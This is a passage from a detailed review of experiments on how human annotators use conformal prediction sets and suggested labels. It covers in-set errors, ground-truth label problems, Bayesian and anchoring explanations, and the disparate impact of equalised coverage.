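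Researchers can narrow the range further by making assumptions about how people use sets. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies strict displays and defines harm as a case where someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the set. It shows that unaided answers are enough to calculate this harm if a set containing the true label never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The harm is then the share of images that people get right alone and whose sets omit the true label, which is 5% in the example. This counts five answers rather than four because a strict display would also have rejected the one answer that stayed right even though the set omitted the true label.

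This assumption rules out part of the bias that researchers want to measure. Under it, someone who would call photograph B a forest unaided could never be drawn to "willow tree" by seeing both labels. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can verify the assumption.

Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption that experiments can test: shortening a list that still includes the true label never lowers people's average success on an image. Under this assumption, the unaided answers in the example only narrow the harm to between 5% and 30%. They report that the gap between the two limits is often large in practice.

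### When the reference label is wrong

All these measures assume that researchers know the true label. If the recorded label is wrong, an annotator who correctly identifies the picture may appear to have made an in-set error, while one who copies the model's mistake may appear right. Researchers may also count a set as missing the true label when it contains it. An unaided control group does not solve the problem, because researchers score its answers against the same wrong labels.

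Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of reference labels matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with a classifier's help and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. In the assisted session, students recorded a diagnosis, saw the classifier's prediction with a confidence score and a heatmap, and could then change their answer.

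The students saw a single predicted label rather than a set, but the researchers measured over-reliance much like the in-set error rate. They counted final answers that agreed with a wrong prediction as a share of all final answers in the session with the classifier. The count included cases where the student had given the same answer before seeing the prediction.

They first scored the answers against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. They then scored them against labels from a panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training, who had not seen the original labels or the classifier's predictions. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, leaving 27 clear ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's published figures.

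| Images and labels | Over-reliance, as a share of all answers | Predictions that count as wrong | How often students agreed with a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 images, original labels | 15.6% | 15 of 50 | 52% |
| 27 clear images, original labels | 11.4% | 7 of 27 | 44% |
| 27 clear images, panel's labels | 7.8% | 6 of 27 | 35% |

Leaving out the indeterminate images and changing the labels on five of the remaining ones halved measured over-reliance, although the students' answers did not change. The first step lowered it from 15.6% to 11.4%, and the second lowered it to 7.8%. It fell partly because fewer predictions counted as wrong. Students' agreement with wrong predictions fell less steeply, from 52% to 35%.

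The original labels recorded no osteoarthritis on those five images, but the panel found it on all of them. The classifier had predicted osteoarthritis on three, so after the labels were corrected, 101 answers that matched its predictions no longer counted as over-reliance. It had predicted no osteoarthritis on the other two, so 51 answers that matched those predictions now counted as over-reliance.

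Judging by the students' first answers, little of the measured over-reliance came from seeing the prediction. Under the original labels, about 398 final answers agreed with a wrong prediction. Only 59 answers changed from right to wrong after the students saw the classifier's output, so at least 85% of those 398 were already wrong. The first answers were as accurate as those in the session without the classifier (60.4% in both), which suggests they were a fair baseline.

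The classifier's measured benefit also depended on which labels were used to score the answers. Under the original labels, its output changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. Under the panel's labels, on the 27 clear images, those counts were 61 and 40. The gain in accuracy between the two sessions fell from 4.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant, to 2.4, which was not significant in the main analysis. Much of the original gain came from the 23 images that the panel could not classify, where the classifier moved students towards the original labels.

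The panel's labels may also be wrong. Its members agreed only slightly before they discussed the images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.181 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The results also depend on how researchers treat the 23 indeterminate images. If all of them count as healthy, over-reliance is 14% of answers, mostly from accepting false alarms. If all of them count as diseased, it is 21%, entirely from accepting the classifier's failure to spot disease. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that two sets of expert labels led to different conclusions about the same students, not that the panel corrected the collection.

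## Why annotators choose a wrong label from the set

Even a study with a good control group and sound reference labels shows that prediction sets lead annotators to choose wrong labels, but not why. The remedy depends on the reason. Annotators who trust the sets too much need better information about how often the sets omit the right label. If the problem is that annotators can't find the right label in a long list, the way the list is presented needs to improve.

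### How different strategies lead to in-set errors

Hullman and colleagues express the ways of using a set as explicit rules, so readers can work out when each rule leads to a wrong choice.

Their first benchmark is an imagined annotator who knows exactly how likely each label is for any image. This annotator learns nothing from seeing a set, so they choose a wrong label from the set only when the image is truly ambiguous. A less demanding benchmark is an annotator who ignores the image but knows which labels were correct in past cases where the same set appeared. If the five labels on the forest screen had mostly appeared with pictures of forests, this annotator would answer "forest" even though it isn't in the set.

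Annotators who form their own judgement and then check it against the set are closer to real people. The annotator who switched from forest to willow tree in the first section followed a rule of this kind. Under that rule, at 90% coverage, an unlisted label has a probability of at most 10%, while the most probable of eight or fewer listed labels must have more. So whenever a set of up to eight labels omits the correct one, this annotator makes an in-set error.

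Hullman and colleagues add a variant in which the annotator also gives credit to labels that resemble a listed one. If "forest" counts as close enough to "willow tree", the annotator who began 90% sure of "forest" ends 84% sure and answers correctly.

Other annotators let the set limit what they consider. The simplest case is the random guesser from the first section, who treats all listed labels as equally likely. Every answer this annotator picks from a set that omits the true label is an in-set error, and so are four in five answers from a set of five that includes it. Participants in the 2022 deferral study did much better. On the 12 images whose sets contained the true label, the RAPS group was wrong 19% of the time. Random guessers would have been wrong at least half the time, because each RAPS set was larger than the D-RAPS set for the same image and so had at least two labels.

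A more realistic annotator reads the set first and then studies the image only to decide among the listed labels. This saves effort, but the annotator chooses a wrong label whenever the set omits the correct one.

A cautious annotator picks the label whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule doesn't favor any label in ordinary image labelling, where every mistake is equally bad, but it can in medicine. A doctor shown melanoma and psoriasis as the candidate labels may choose melanoma because missing it would be far worse, even if psoriasis is more likely. If the patient has psoriasis, the doctor's answer counts as an in-set error, even though the choice was deliberate and defensible.

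When the set omits the correct label, a high rate of wrong answers chosen from the set can't show which strategy people used. Someone who checks a weak hunch against the set and someone who considers only the listed labels would both choose a wrong label from it, such as "willow tree". Participants reported both approaches in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024).

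### What a reasonable annotator would do

The checking rule is a mistake because it ignores how strong the annotator's own evidence was. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence, accounts for this, but it can also lead annotators to choose a wrong label from the set.

Suppose an annotator looks at a blurred picture and gives a probability of 0.6 to forest and 0.4 to willow tree. A set then appears that includes willow tree but not forest. If sets miss the true label 10% of the time, two possibilities remain:

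- The picture shows a forest and the set missed it: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- The picture shows a willow tree and the set included it: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Suppose an annotator gives "forest" a probability of 0.6 and the labels in the model's set a combined 0.4, and "forest" is not in the set. If sets miss the true label 10% of the time, the annotator's belief in "forest" should fall to (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.14. If sets for images as hard as this one miss half the time, the belief stays at (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.6.

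This calculation uses only the chance that a set includes or misses the true label, but the annotator has seen a particular list. Strictly, they should compare how often exactly this list would appear for a forest and for a willow tree. The calculation assumes that the list is as common among the sets that miss the true label for a forest as among the sets that include it for a willow tree. That assumption fails if the classifier often mistakes forests for willow trees. If the list were six times as common among the sets that miss, 0.06 would become 0.36 and the two labels would be equally likely.

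At a 10% miss rate, an annotator should therefore keep an unlisted answer only if they originally thought it more than nine times as likely as the best listed label. The annotator in the first section gave forest 90% and willow tree 5%, a ratio of 18, so they should keep forest. Bayes' rule would leave forest at about 61% and they would answer correctly, whereas the checking rule left it at just under 10%. The annotator who began at 0.6 falls below the ninefold threshold and should answer "willow tree".

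That answer will be right in about 86% of such cases. The other 14% are in-set errors, all on sets that missed the true label. So a reasonable person who trusts the average coverage will choose a wrong label whenever the set misses and their own evidence is too weak to outweigh it. In the 2022 deferral study, only about 28% of unaided answers to the three images with missed sets were right, which suggests that most people's evidence was weak. Even if the annotator in the example had known that 20% of the sets missed, rather than the advertised 10%, their belief in forest would still have fallen to 0.27.

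How much a label's omission should change an annotator's belief depends on the miss rate for that kind of item, which can be far from the average. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* found that plant identification sets built for 90% coverage had coverage below 50% for 421 of 1,081 species. An annotator who suspects one of those species should not rule it out just because the set omits it. Miss rates can be even higher for hard images. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, lists of the model's ten most probable labels omitted the true label for 40% of one group of hard, corrupted images and 80% of another. At an 80% miss rate, a label's omission is evidence for it, and the belief in forest should rise from 0.6 to 0.86. Annotators rarely get such figures and instead see the same number for every image, such as "90% sure".

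Whether "bias" is the right word depends on the standard of comparison. Psychologists usually use it to mean a systematic departure from good reasoning, which the in-set error rate doesn't measure. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to studies that define appropriate reliance as accepting a model's recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information but doesn't know the answers. They say people over-rely if they accept recommendations that differ from their own judgment more often than this decision-maker would. The annotator who moves from forest to willow tree over-relies by the usual definition, because the set was wrong, but not by theirs.

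### Limits on attention and knowledge

Annotators who trust that the list is likely to contain the correct label may switch from an unlisted label to a listed one, but that trust gives them no reason to prefer one listed label to another. Someone who would call photograph B a forest without help should still do so when the list includes both "willow tree" and "forest". If they switch to "willow tree", they may have taken the order of the labels as a hint about which one the model scored highest, which is reasonable if the display ranks them. If the order is random, the switch needs another explanation.

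One possible explanation is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An annotator who reads down the list and stops at the first label that fits will choose "willow tree" without considering "forest", the next label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large sets may encourage this because annotators must consider many wrong labels before they reach the right one.

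Looking beyond the list takes effort too. Hullman and colleagues connect this to rational inattention, an economic model in which people think harder only when they expect the benefit to justify the effort. Participants in the Zhang experiment earned $0.25 for each correct answer, and those who rejected the suggestions had to search for another label among 1,000 possible labels. Suppose a participant thinks that searching would raise their chance of being right from 30% to 50%. The search would then earn them an extra 5 cents on average, which is worth 15 seconds of their time if they value it at $12 an hour. If finding the label would take a minute, they do better to pick a listed label, even though they think it is probably wrong.

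Annotators also may not know that the right label exists. Someone can recognise a group of trees without knowing whether the task calls it "forest", "woodland" or something else. The 2022 results can't rule out this explanation.

An annotator who chooses a wrong label from the set to save effort, or for lack of knowledge, may still believe that the picture shows a forest. Asking annotators to say in their own words what they think the picture shows would reveal cases where the set changed their answer but not their belief.

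### The dispute over anchoring

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) link anchoring to limited effort in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They argue that people start from the model's answer and stop adjusting too soon because adjustment takes time. Their formula combines evidence from the item with evidence from the model's output, which is weighted by an exponent β. β is 1 in Bayes' rule and larger when people anchor. In the forest example, the set multiplies the odds of forest by 1/9 when β is 1. When β is 2, it multiplies them by 1/81, and the belief in forest falls to about 0.02 instead of 0.14.

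Rastogi and colleagues tested the role of time by asking 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Each worker saw a model's prediction and had between 10 and 25 seconds per student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Workers rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

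In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), Jason Collins argues that anchoring is the wrong name for following advice like this. Rastogi and colleagues told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched that figure, but only 58% of the predictions displayed in the test were right. Workers who believed what the researchers had told and shown them had good reason to follow the model, unlike people whose estimates drift towards a number from a wheel of fortune. To avoid all harm from the model's mistakes, they would have had to ignore it and lose its help when it was right. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people overrule models that are more accurate than they are.

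Workers who believe a false accuracy figure can easily appear to have a large β. If a model is equally accurate for passes and fails, 85% accuracy should multiply the odds of its answer by about 5.7, while 58% accuracy should multiply them by only 1.4. Workers who followed Bayes' rule but believed the 85% figure would appear to have a β of about 5 if researchers used the true 58% to calculate it. The formula allows for such beliefs because it uses the reliability that the worker perceives. But Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often workers agreed with the model, and that measure can't show whether workers gave the model's answer too much weight or overestimated its accuracy.

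Defenders of the anchoring explanation can reply that useful advice justifies only a limited shift towards it. Psychologists have also found that people shift their numerical estimates towards advice they have been told is useless, which trust in the advice can't easily explain. It is less clear whether people do the same when they choose between labels.

The effect of time doesn't establish that anchoring is the cause. The stated accuracy was the same at every time limit, which seems to favour anchoring, but people with more time can also learn more from a student's record, which gives them better grounds to reject a false prediction. Collins adds that the result barely reaches statistical significance, and that the workers may have been deferring to the model by default rather than adjusting away from its prediction.

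A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 workers, offers better evidence that trust matters. Two groups had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction, but only one group saw a message about the model's confidence. When these predictions were wrong, the group with the message got 43.8% of the answers right, and the other group got 37.5%. This suggests that people follow a model less when they learn that its confidence is low. But workers who saw no predictions got about 62% right on the same kind of trial, so the message removed only part of the harm. The rest could reflect anchoring or continued belief in the 85% figure.

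### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of this evidence comes from prediction sets. To test the explanations on sets, researchers could have annotators label images without a set and later label the same images on a lenient display. They could then vary one feature at a time and compare how often annotators switched to a wrong label from the set.

| Change | What the result would show |
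|---|---|
| Keep the test images the same, but vary how often the sets for other images miss, and tell annotators the true rate | If trust in coverage is the cause, annotators will follow the sets less when misses are common |
| Shuffle the listed labels and say that their order means nothing | If annotators stop at the first acceptable label, they will choose wrong labels more often when these come early |
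| Make unlisted labels quicker to select | If search effort is the cause, in-set errors will fall |
| Teach annotators all the labels beforehand | If they didn't know which labels existed, in-set errors will fall |
| Draw the listed labels at random in front of the annotator | If anchoring is the cause, answers will still move towards the listed labels |

A menu that makes labels quicker to select may also show annotators which labels exist, so researchers should teach every group the labels before varying the menu. Any randomly drawn labels should exclude the model's suggestions. The extra group in Babbar's thesis saw three random labels beside the model's best guess, so those participants still had a reason to read the list.

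Guo and colleagues offer a way to tell whether people rely on a model too often or at the wrong times. For example, an annotator and a model might disagree on 100 images, half of them blurred and half clear. On the blurred images, the model is right 80% of the time and the annotator 10%. On the clear images, the model is right 40% of the time and the annotator 50%.

| What the annotator does | Suggestions followed | Right answers | Wrong suggestions followed |
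|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model on blurred images only | 50 | 65 | 10 |
| Always follows the model | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Follows the model on a random half of each group | 50 | 45 | 20 |

The best available policy is to follow the model only on blurred images, though the annotator still accepts ten wrong suggestions. Compared with that policy, an annotator who always follows the model gets five fewer answers right because they rely on it too much. One who follows it at random gets 20 fewer right, despite accepting as many suggestions as under the best policy. A general warning to trust the model less might help the annotator who always follows it, but the one who follows it at random needs to know which images the model handles badly.

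A prediction set doesn't recommend a single label, so to apply this method, researchers would need to choose one to treat as the suggestion. They could ask annotators to rank several labels while working alone, and then use the highest-ranked label that appears in the set.

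## Larger experiments on set size and missing labels

The 2022 deferral study had 60 participants and only three images whose prediction sets omitted the correct label. Two experiments from 2024 recruited 600 people each and included groups who worked without help, so they better test whether prediction sets make annotators more accurate. In her March post *conformal prediction and people* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman could still point to only a "handful of controlled studies" of people using prediction sets, one of them from her own laboratory.

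### Ordinary and corrupted photographs

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, the study from Hullman's laboratory, Zhang and colleagues divided their recruits equally among four displays: no predictions, the model's top-1 label, its top-10 list, or a RAPS set with a coverage target of 95%. Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet and could answer with any of its 1,000 labels, so the displays were lenient. The top-1 and top-10 displays included the model's probability for each label, while the RAPS display listed the labels in order of the model's confidence without probabilities.

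Of each person's 16 photographs, four were ordinary and 12 had been corrupted with severe blur, snow or frost, which made the classifier less accurate and broke the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires. The photographs came from a pool of 80, which the researchers had sorted into eight groups of ten by corruption, difficulty and the size of the RAPS set. They counted a photograph as hard if the model gave its true label a probability below about 49%, so the hard groups show how people perform when the model does badly. Nobody could sort new photographs this way without knowing their true labels.

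Every display helped on average, as the table shows.

| Photographs | No display | Top-1 | Top-10 | RAPS | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

On ordinary photographs, people with RAPS sets did no better than people with a single label, or than the model's best guess. The sets had a small advantage on corrupted photographs.

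On the hard ordinary photographs, people with RAPS labelled 74.2% correctly when the sets were small, averaging 8.0 labels, and 52.8% when they were large, averaging 51.5. (The paper's discussion of this result gives the averages as 2.6 and 19.5, but its summary of the pool lists those figures for the easy photographs.) The photographs themselves account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured each answer's distance from the true label in a tree of related categories. The answers of people who saw no predictions were also further from the true label on the photographs with large sets, averaging 3.8 steps compared with 2.4 on those with small sets.

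The easy corrupted photographs are a cleaner test of what extra labels do, because all three displays always contained the true label. People got 89.6% right with one label, 85.7% with ten and 79.5% with a RAPS set. The ten-point gap between the top-1 and RAPS groups therefore reflects how well people used a display that included the answer. The number of labels shown can't fully explain the results, because half of these RAPS sets averaged only five labels, fewer than the top-10 list. The researchers suggest that the probabilities beside the top-10 labels helped people find the right one.

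### Passing over the right label

Annotators often choose a wrong label even when the right one is displayed. Zhang and colleagues report that when annotators answered wrongly on ordinary photographs, the true label was in the display 60% of the time with RAPS and 80% with the top-10 list.

These figures look too low given how often the displayed labels included the true one. The RAPS sets missed the true label for only two of the 40 ordinary photographs, so it could have been missing for only about 5% of answers. Since 27% of answers were wrong, at least 22 of every 27 errors, or about 81%, must have been made with the true label on the screen. The same calculation for the top-10 list gives about 90%. The researchers may have counted only errors in which people chose another displayed label, and left out those in which people searched elsewhere. By either count, missing labels did not cause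 most errors on ordinary photographs.

When people who saw a display answered wrongly, their answers were at least closer to the truth. On easy ordinary photographs, their wrong answers were between one and two steps from the true label, compared with between two and three for people who saw no display. The "willow tree" answer to the forest picture was likewise wrong but nearly right. Closer errors would be an improvement for a project that only needs to tell plants from animals, but not for one that needs the exact species.

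### What happened when displays left the label out

Displays did harm on the hard corrupted photographs. For each group of ten photographs, the table gives the number whose display included the true label and the accuracy of the people who saw the display.

| Display | Smaller sets: label shown | Smaller sets: accuracy | Larger sets: label shown | Larger sets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6% | | 52.2% |
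| Top-1 | 0 of 10 | 16.9% | 1 of 10 | 40.9% |
| Top-10 | 6 of 10 | 36.3% | 2 of 10 | 30.1% |
| RAPS | 9 of 10 | 45.1% | 9 of 10 | 51.1% |

"Smaller" and "larger" refer to the RAPS sets for those photographs, which averaged 30.1 and 90.8 labels.

The top-10 list raised accuracy by about 13 points where it included the true label for six photographs in ten, and lowered it by 22 points where it included the true label for only two in ten. The 22-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% ranges for accuracy are far apart (25% to 34% with the list, 47% to 58% without). The evidence that a single wrong label did harm in the smaller-set group is weaker, because the ranges overlap slightly (accuracy was 16.9% with the label and 23.6% without).

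The table doesn't give separate results for the photographs whose top-10 lists omitted the true label, but the overall results allow a rough estimate. In the larger-set group, people without a display got the equivalent of 5.2 out of ten photographs right, and people with the list got 3.0. If people with and without the list did equally well on the two photographs whose lists included the true label, the whole loss of 2.2 falls on the other eight, where accuracy dropped by about 28 percentage points. That is somewhat more than the 17 to 21 points estimated for the missed sets of 2022. If the list helped on the first two, as one would expect, the drop on the other eight was even larger.

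The same calculation for the top-1 display gives a drop of about 13 points on the nine photographs where the label was wrong. So on nearly the same photographs, ten wrong labels did about twice as much harm as one. A single wrong label is easy to spot, and rejecting it leaves the annotator with no other suggestion. In a list of ten, at least one label will often look plausible. Participants' behaviour fits this explanation, since 60% of the top-1 group searched the category tree for a better label, compared with about a quarter of those who saw longer displays.

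RAPS did much better than the top-10 list in both groups because its sets grew long enough to include the true label for nine photographs in ten. But on the photographs with larger sets, people shown RAPS sets still answered correctly only half the time, about as often as people with a search box and no suggestions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it may be better to withhold predictions for such photographs. They have no firm explanation for why unaided people did so much better on the photographs with larger sets.

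These results barely test what happens when prediction sets fail, because only four of the 80 photographs had RAPS sets without the true label. If participants saw the photographs in balanced numbers, as the design intended, the RAPS group gave about 120 answers to those four, not many more than the 90 answers on missed sets in 2022, and the paper doesn't report them separately. Coverage was also higher for the chosen photographs than for similar ones. It was 95% for the corrupted photographs in the pool, which matched the target, but across all the photographs with the same five kinds of corruption it ranged from 91% for one kind of blur to 72% for another.

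### How participants used the displays

Zhang and colleagues also counted the people who took every one of their answers from the display.

| Display | Ordinary photographs (4 each) | Corrupted photographs (12 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 39% | 3% |
| Top-10 | 95% | 25% |
| RAPS | 90% | 48% |

These figures exaggerate how much more sceptical people became when the photographs were corrupted, because staying within the display 12 times is harder than doing so four times. If everyone in the RAPS group had the same chance of staying within the set on each photograph, that chance would be about 97% for uncorrupted photographs and 94% for corrupted ones, which is a small change. For the top-10 list, the equivalent figures are about 99% and 89%, so people did leave it more often when it was less reliable. But a quarter of them never left it, although on average it omitted the true label for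 between three and four of their 12 corrupted photographs.

At the end, participants could describe how they had worked. In the RAPS group, 39% said they looked at the set first and then checked it against their own judgement, and 23% said they formed their own idea first. In the top-1 group, those shares were 17% and 23%. Only 1% to 3% said they had ignored the predictions. Small differences mean little here, because these are self-reports and two researchers split the work of categorising them.

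A quarter of the top-10 group, and about a tenth of the others, said they consulted the predictions only when the photograph was too hard to recognise. People and models tend to fail on the same images, so this sensible-sounding strategy led participants to seek help when the list was most likely to omit the answer. One participant wrote that when unsure, "I relied on the AI and went with their label."

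Participants were willing to pay about the same amount for each display, including the one that helped them most. To use the same display for another 16 photographs, they offered an average of $1.78 for RAPS, $1.84 for the top-10 list and $1.70 for a single label. Each display had raised their earnings by about a dollar. Participants in the 2022 study trusted sets more than single labels and found them more useful, but those in the larger study showed no such preference in what they offered to pay.

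### A trial with matched coverage

A top-10 list and a RAPS set can differ in both coverage and length, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Jesse Cresswell and three colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often the model's top-3 list contained the true label, then building RAPS sets to match that coverage. They also preregistered the trial, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

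The trial used three tasks. In one, participants identified everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles and shown for only 0.22 seconds. In another, they chose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment. In the third, they decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw top-3 lists and 50 saw RAPS sets. Another 150 people took part in follow-up experiments.

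The design avoids several weaknesses of the 2022 study. The researchers drew the items at random, told participants the measured coverage, and listed every valid class on the screen. Participants had 20 practice rounds and saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how often the suggestions failed. They could choose any class, unlike those who used the strict display in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment with 2,751 participants.

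RAPS sets beat both alternatives on all three tasks. The next table gives the difference between groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A value of 0.5 is usually called a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Average RAPS set | RAPS against no help | RAPS against top-3 | Top-3 against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Emotions | 2.49 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
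| Names | 1.82 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On the emotion task, people got 59.1% right with RAPS sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists. Neither display made people consistently faster.

Because coverage was nearly the same, the advantage must come from the sets being shorter on average, from their varying length, or from both. A follow-up suggests that length matters. The researchers rebuilt the emotion sets with less careful settings, which raised the average from 2.49 labels to 2.77 at the same coverage target, and a new group got 56.9% right. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but fewer sets contained a single label, and single-label sets helped people most.

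The emotion sets contained the true label 91.8% of the time, but people answered correctly only 59.1% of the time. So at least 80% of their errors came when the right answer was in the set, much as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. People chose 92% of their answers from the sets, so on the sets that contained the true label, the in-set error rate must have been between roughly 27% and 44%. That is worse than the 0.189 of the 2022 RAPS group on such sets, yet the emotion sets clearly raised accuracy. The model's own best guess was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have been more accurate if they had copied it. On the object task, even people without help were more accurate than the model's best guess.

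### Missed sets in the 2024 trial

The researchers don't report separately how people answered when the set omitted the true label. The closest figure is the adoption rate, the share of answers that people took from the displayed labels. With RAPS sets, it was 95% for objects, 92% for emotions and 99% for names, each within about a percentage point of the stated coverage. With top-3 lists, it was one to three points above the stated coverage. They suggest that the varying length of the RAPS sets may have helped people judge when to trust them.

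Matching averages don't establish this. If 8% of sets omit the true label and people reject 8% of sets, they could be rejecting exactly the sets that omit it, or rejecting at random and accepting 92% of those sets. The published rates rule out perfect judgement in some cases. For objects, the top-3 lists omitted the true label for 5% of items, but only 3% of answers came from outside the lists. Even if people gave all of those answers when the true label was missing, they still chose a wrong label from about two in five of the lists that omitted it, and the true share was probably higher.

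People seem to respond to the coverage figure itself. When the researchers replaced the object classifier with a weaker one, they lowered the stated coverage from about 94% to about 80%, and adoption fell. This suggests that in-set errors come partly from reasonable trust in the stated coverage, although the weaker model's sets may also have been easier to recognise as wrong.

The results for individual objects also hint at harm. The model was inaccurate on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people shown its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. They did better on others, including sandals and candles. The researchers had not planned this comparison and don't report coverage for each object, so sets that left out the correct label are a likely but unproven cause of the harm.

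### Unequal benefits and the case for equal set sizes

A system that helps on average could still disadvantage some groups of people if some kinds of item get worse sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this with 600 new participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024; final version presented at ICLR 2025). Participants identified the occupation of people in photographs, matched short biographies to occupations, or named the emotion in recordings of actors. They compared the benefit of sets across age groups for the photographs and between women and men for the other two tasks.

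They tested equalised coverage, a standard remedy for misses that fall unevenly across groups. It calibrates on each group separately so that every group gets about 90% coverage, which other researchers had widely accepted as fair. For each task, 50 people saw ordinary conformal sets, 50 saw sets with equalised coverage, 50 saw sets from a non-conformal method called average-k, and 50 saw no sets.

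The researchers measured benefit by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with sets divided by the odds without them. For someone who is right 60% of the time alone, an odds ratio of 1.37 means being right 67% of the time with sets, and 0.91 means 58%. They then divided the highest group odds ratio by the lowest. A result of 1 means every group benefited equally.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap between groups | Gap in average set size | Inequality of benefit |
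|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equalised coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equalised coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Recordings | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equalised coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

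Equalising coverage made the benefit less equal on all three tasks. This happened because raising coverage for a group that is hard for the model to classify requires adding labels to its sets, while sets for the easy group can shrink. In the photograph task, people listed as younger in the dataset were the easiest for the model to classify, and equalised sets gave an odds ratio of 1.37 for them. For older people, the ratio fell from 1.08 with ordinary sets to 0.91 with equalised sets, which would mean that the equalised sets made participants worse at identifying older people's occupations.

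Across the tasks and displays, differences in benefit were associated with differences in set size but not with differences in coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* therefore recommends equal set sizes, or equal shares of single-label sets, instead of equal coverage. Participants behaved more like the random guesser simulated in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, whose chance of being right falls with every label added, than like the simulated expert verifier.

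The evidence for equal set sizes is weaker than the evidence against equal coverage. On the biographies, average-k produced sets whose sizes differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet the inequality of benefit was 1.34, the highest for that task, so equal sizes were evidently not enough there. The harm to older people is also uncertain. They appear in only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each display would have received about 160 answers about them, and the odds ratio of 0.91 is not significantly different from 1.

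Making set sizes equal also has a drawback, because if the model does worse on one group, more of that group's sets will omit the true label. The participants could choose labels outside the set and learned the right answer after every trial, both of which limit the harm from missing labels. Annotators in ordinary work rarely get such feedback, and a strict display would stop them from choosing a label outside the set. Missing labels could matter more under those conditions than they did in this experiment.

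### When coverage fails outside the experiments

Across the larger experiments, sets raise accuracy on average when they nearly always contain the true label, and the top-10 results show how large the loss can be when they don't. Suppose a set raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on items where it contains the true label and lowers it by 20 on items where it doesn't. At 90% coverage, the net gain is 7 points. The gain disappears when coverage falls to two thirds, and at 25% coverage there is a net loss of 12.5 points.

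Coverage that low is plausible. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with sets built for 90% coverage. On test patients from the original dataset, four of the five reached the target. On a demonstration set of records from a different hospital database, coverage for all five was between 21% and 25%. The only possible answers were disease and no disease, so a set that missed the correct answer either contained only the wrong one or was empty.

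That study had no doctors using the sets, so it doesn't show how many of them would have followed a wrong one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* didn't have doctors use the sets either. It compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely. Clinicians would face the same problem as people labeling the easy corrupted photographs, where extra labels were associated with more mistakes even though the right answer was always on the screen.

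Annotators in the experiments also could not reject a set and ask for another. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that in work on prediction sets as decision support, a person typically receives one set and then makes the final judgement. An annotator who suspects that the label is missing has to search alone, and people in the top-10 group often settled for a listed label instead. No one in these experiments saw long sets that also often missed the correct label, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such sets would still help. Annotators might take the length as a sign that the model is unsure, but they would also have more wrong labels to choose from.

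## Annotators and reviewers who see suggested labels

Annotators often approve or correct labels that a model has already assigned, instead of seeing a prediction set. Accepting the label finishes the item, whereas an annotator who trusts a set still has to choose from it. This difference limits what research on suggested labels can show about sets. But some of these studies are closer to everyday labelling work than the image experiments are, and a few used ranked lists that lacked the right answer.

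### How suggestions change the labels

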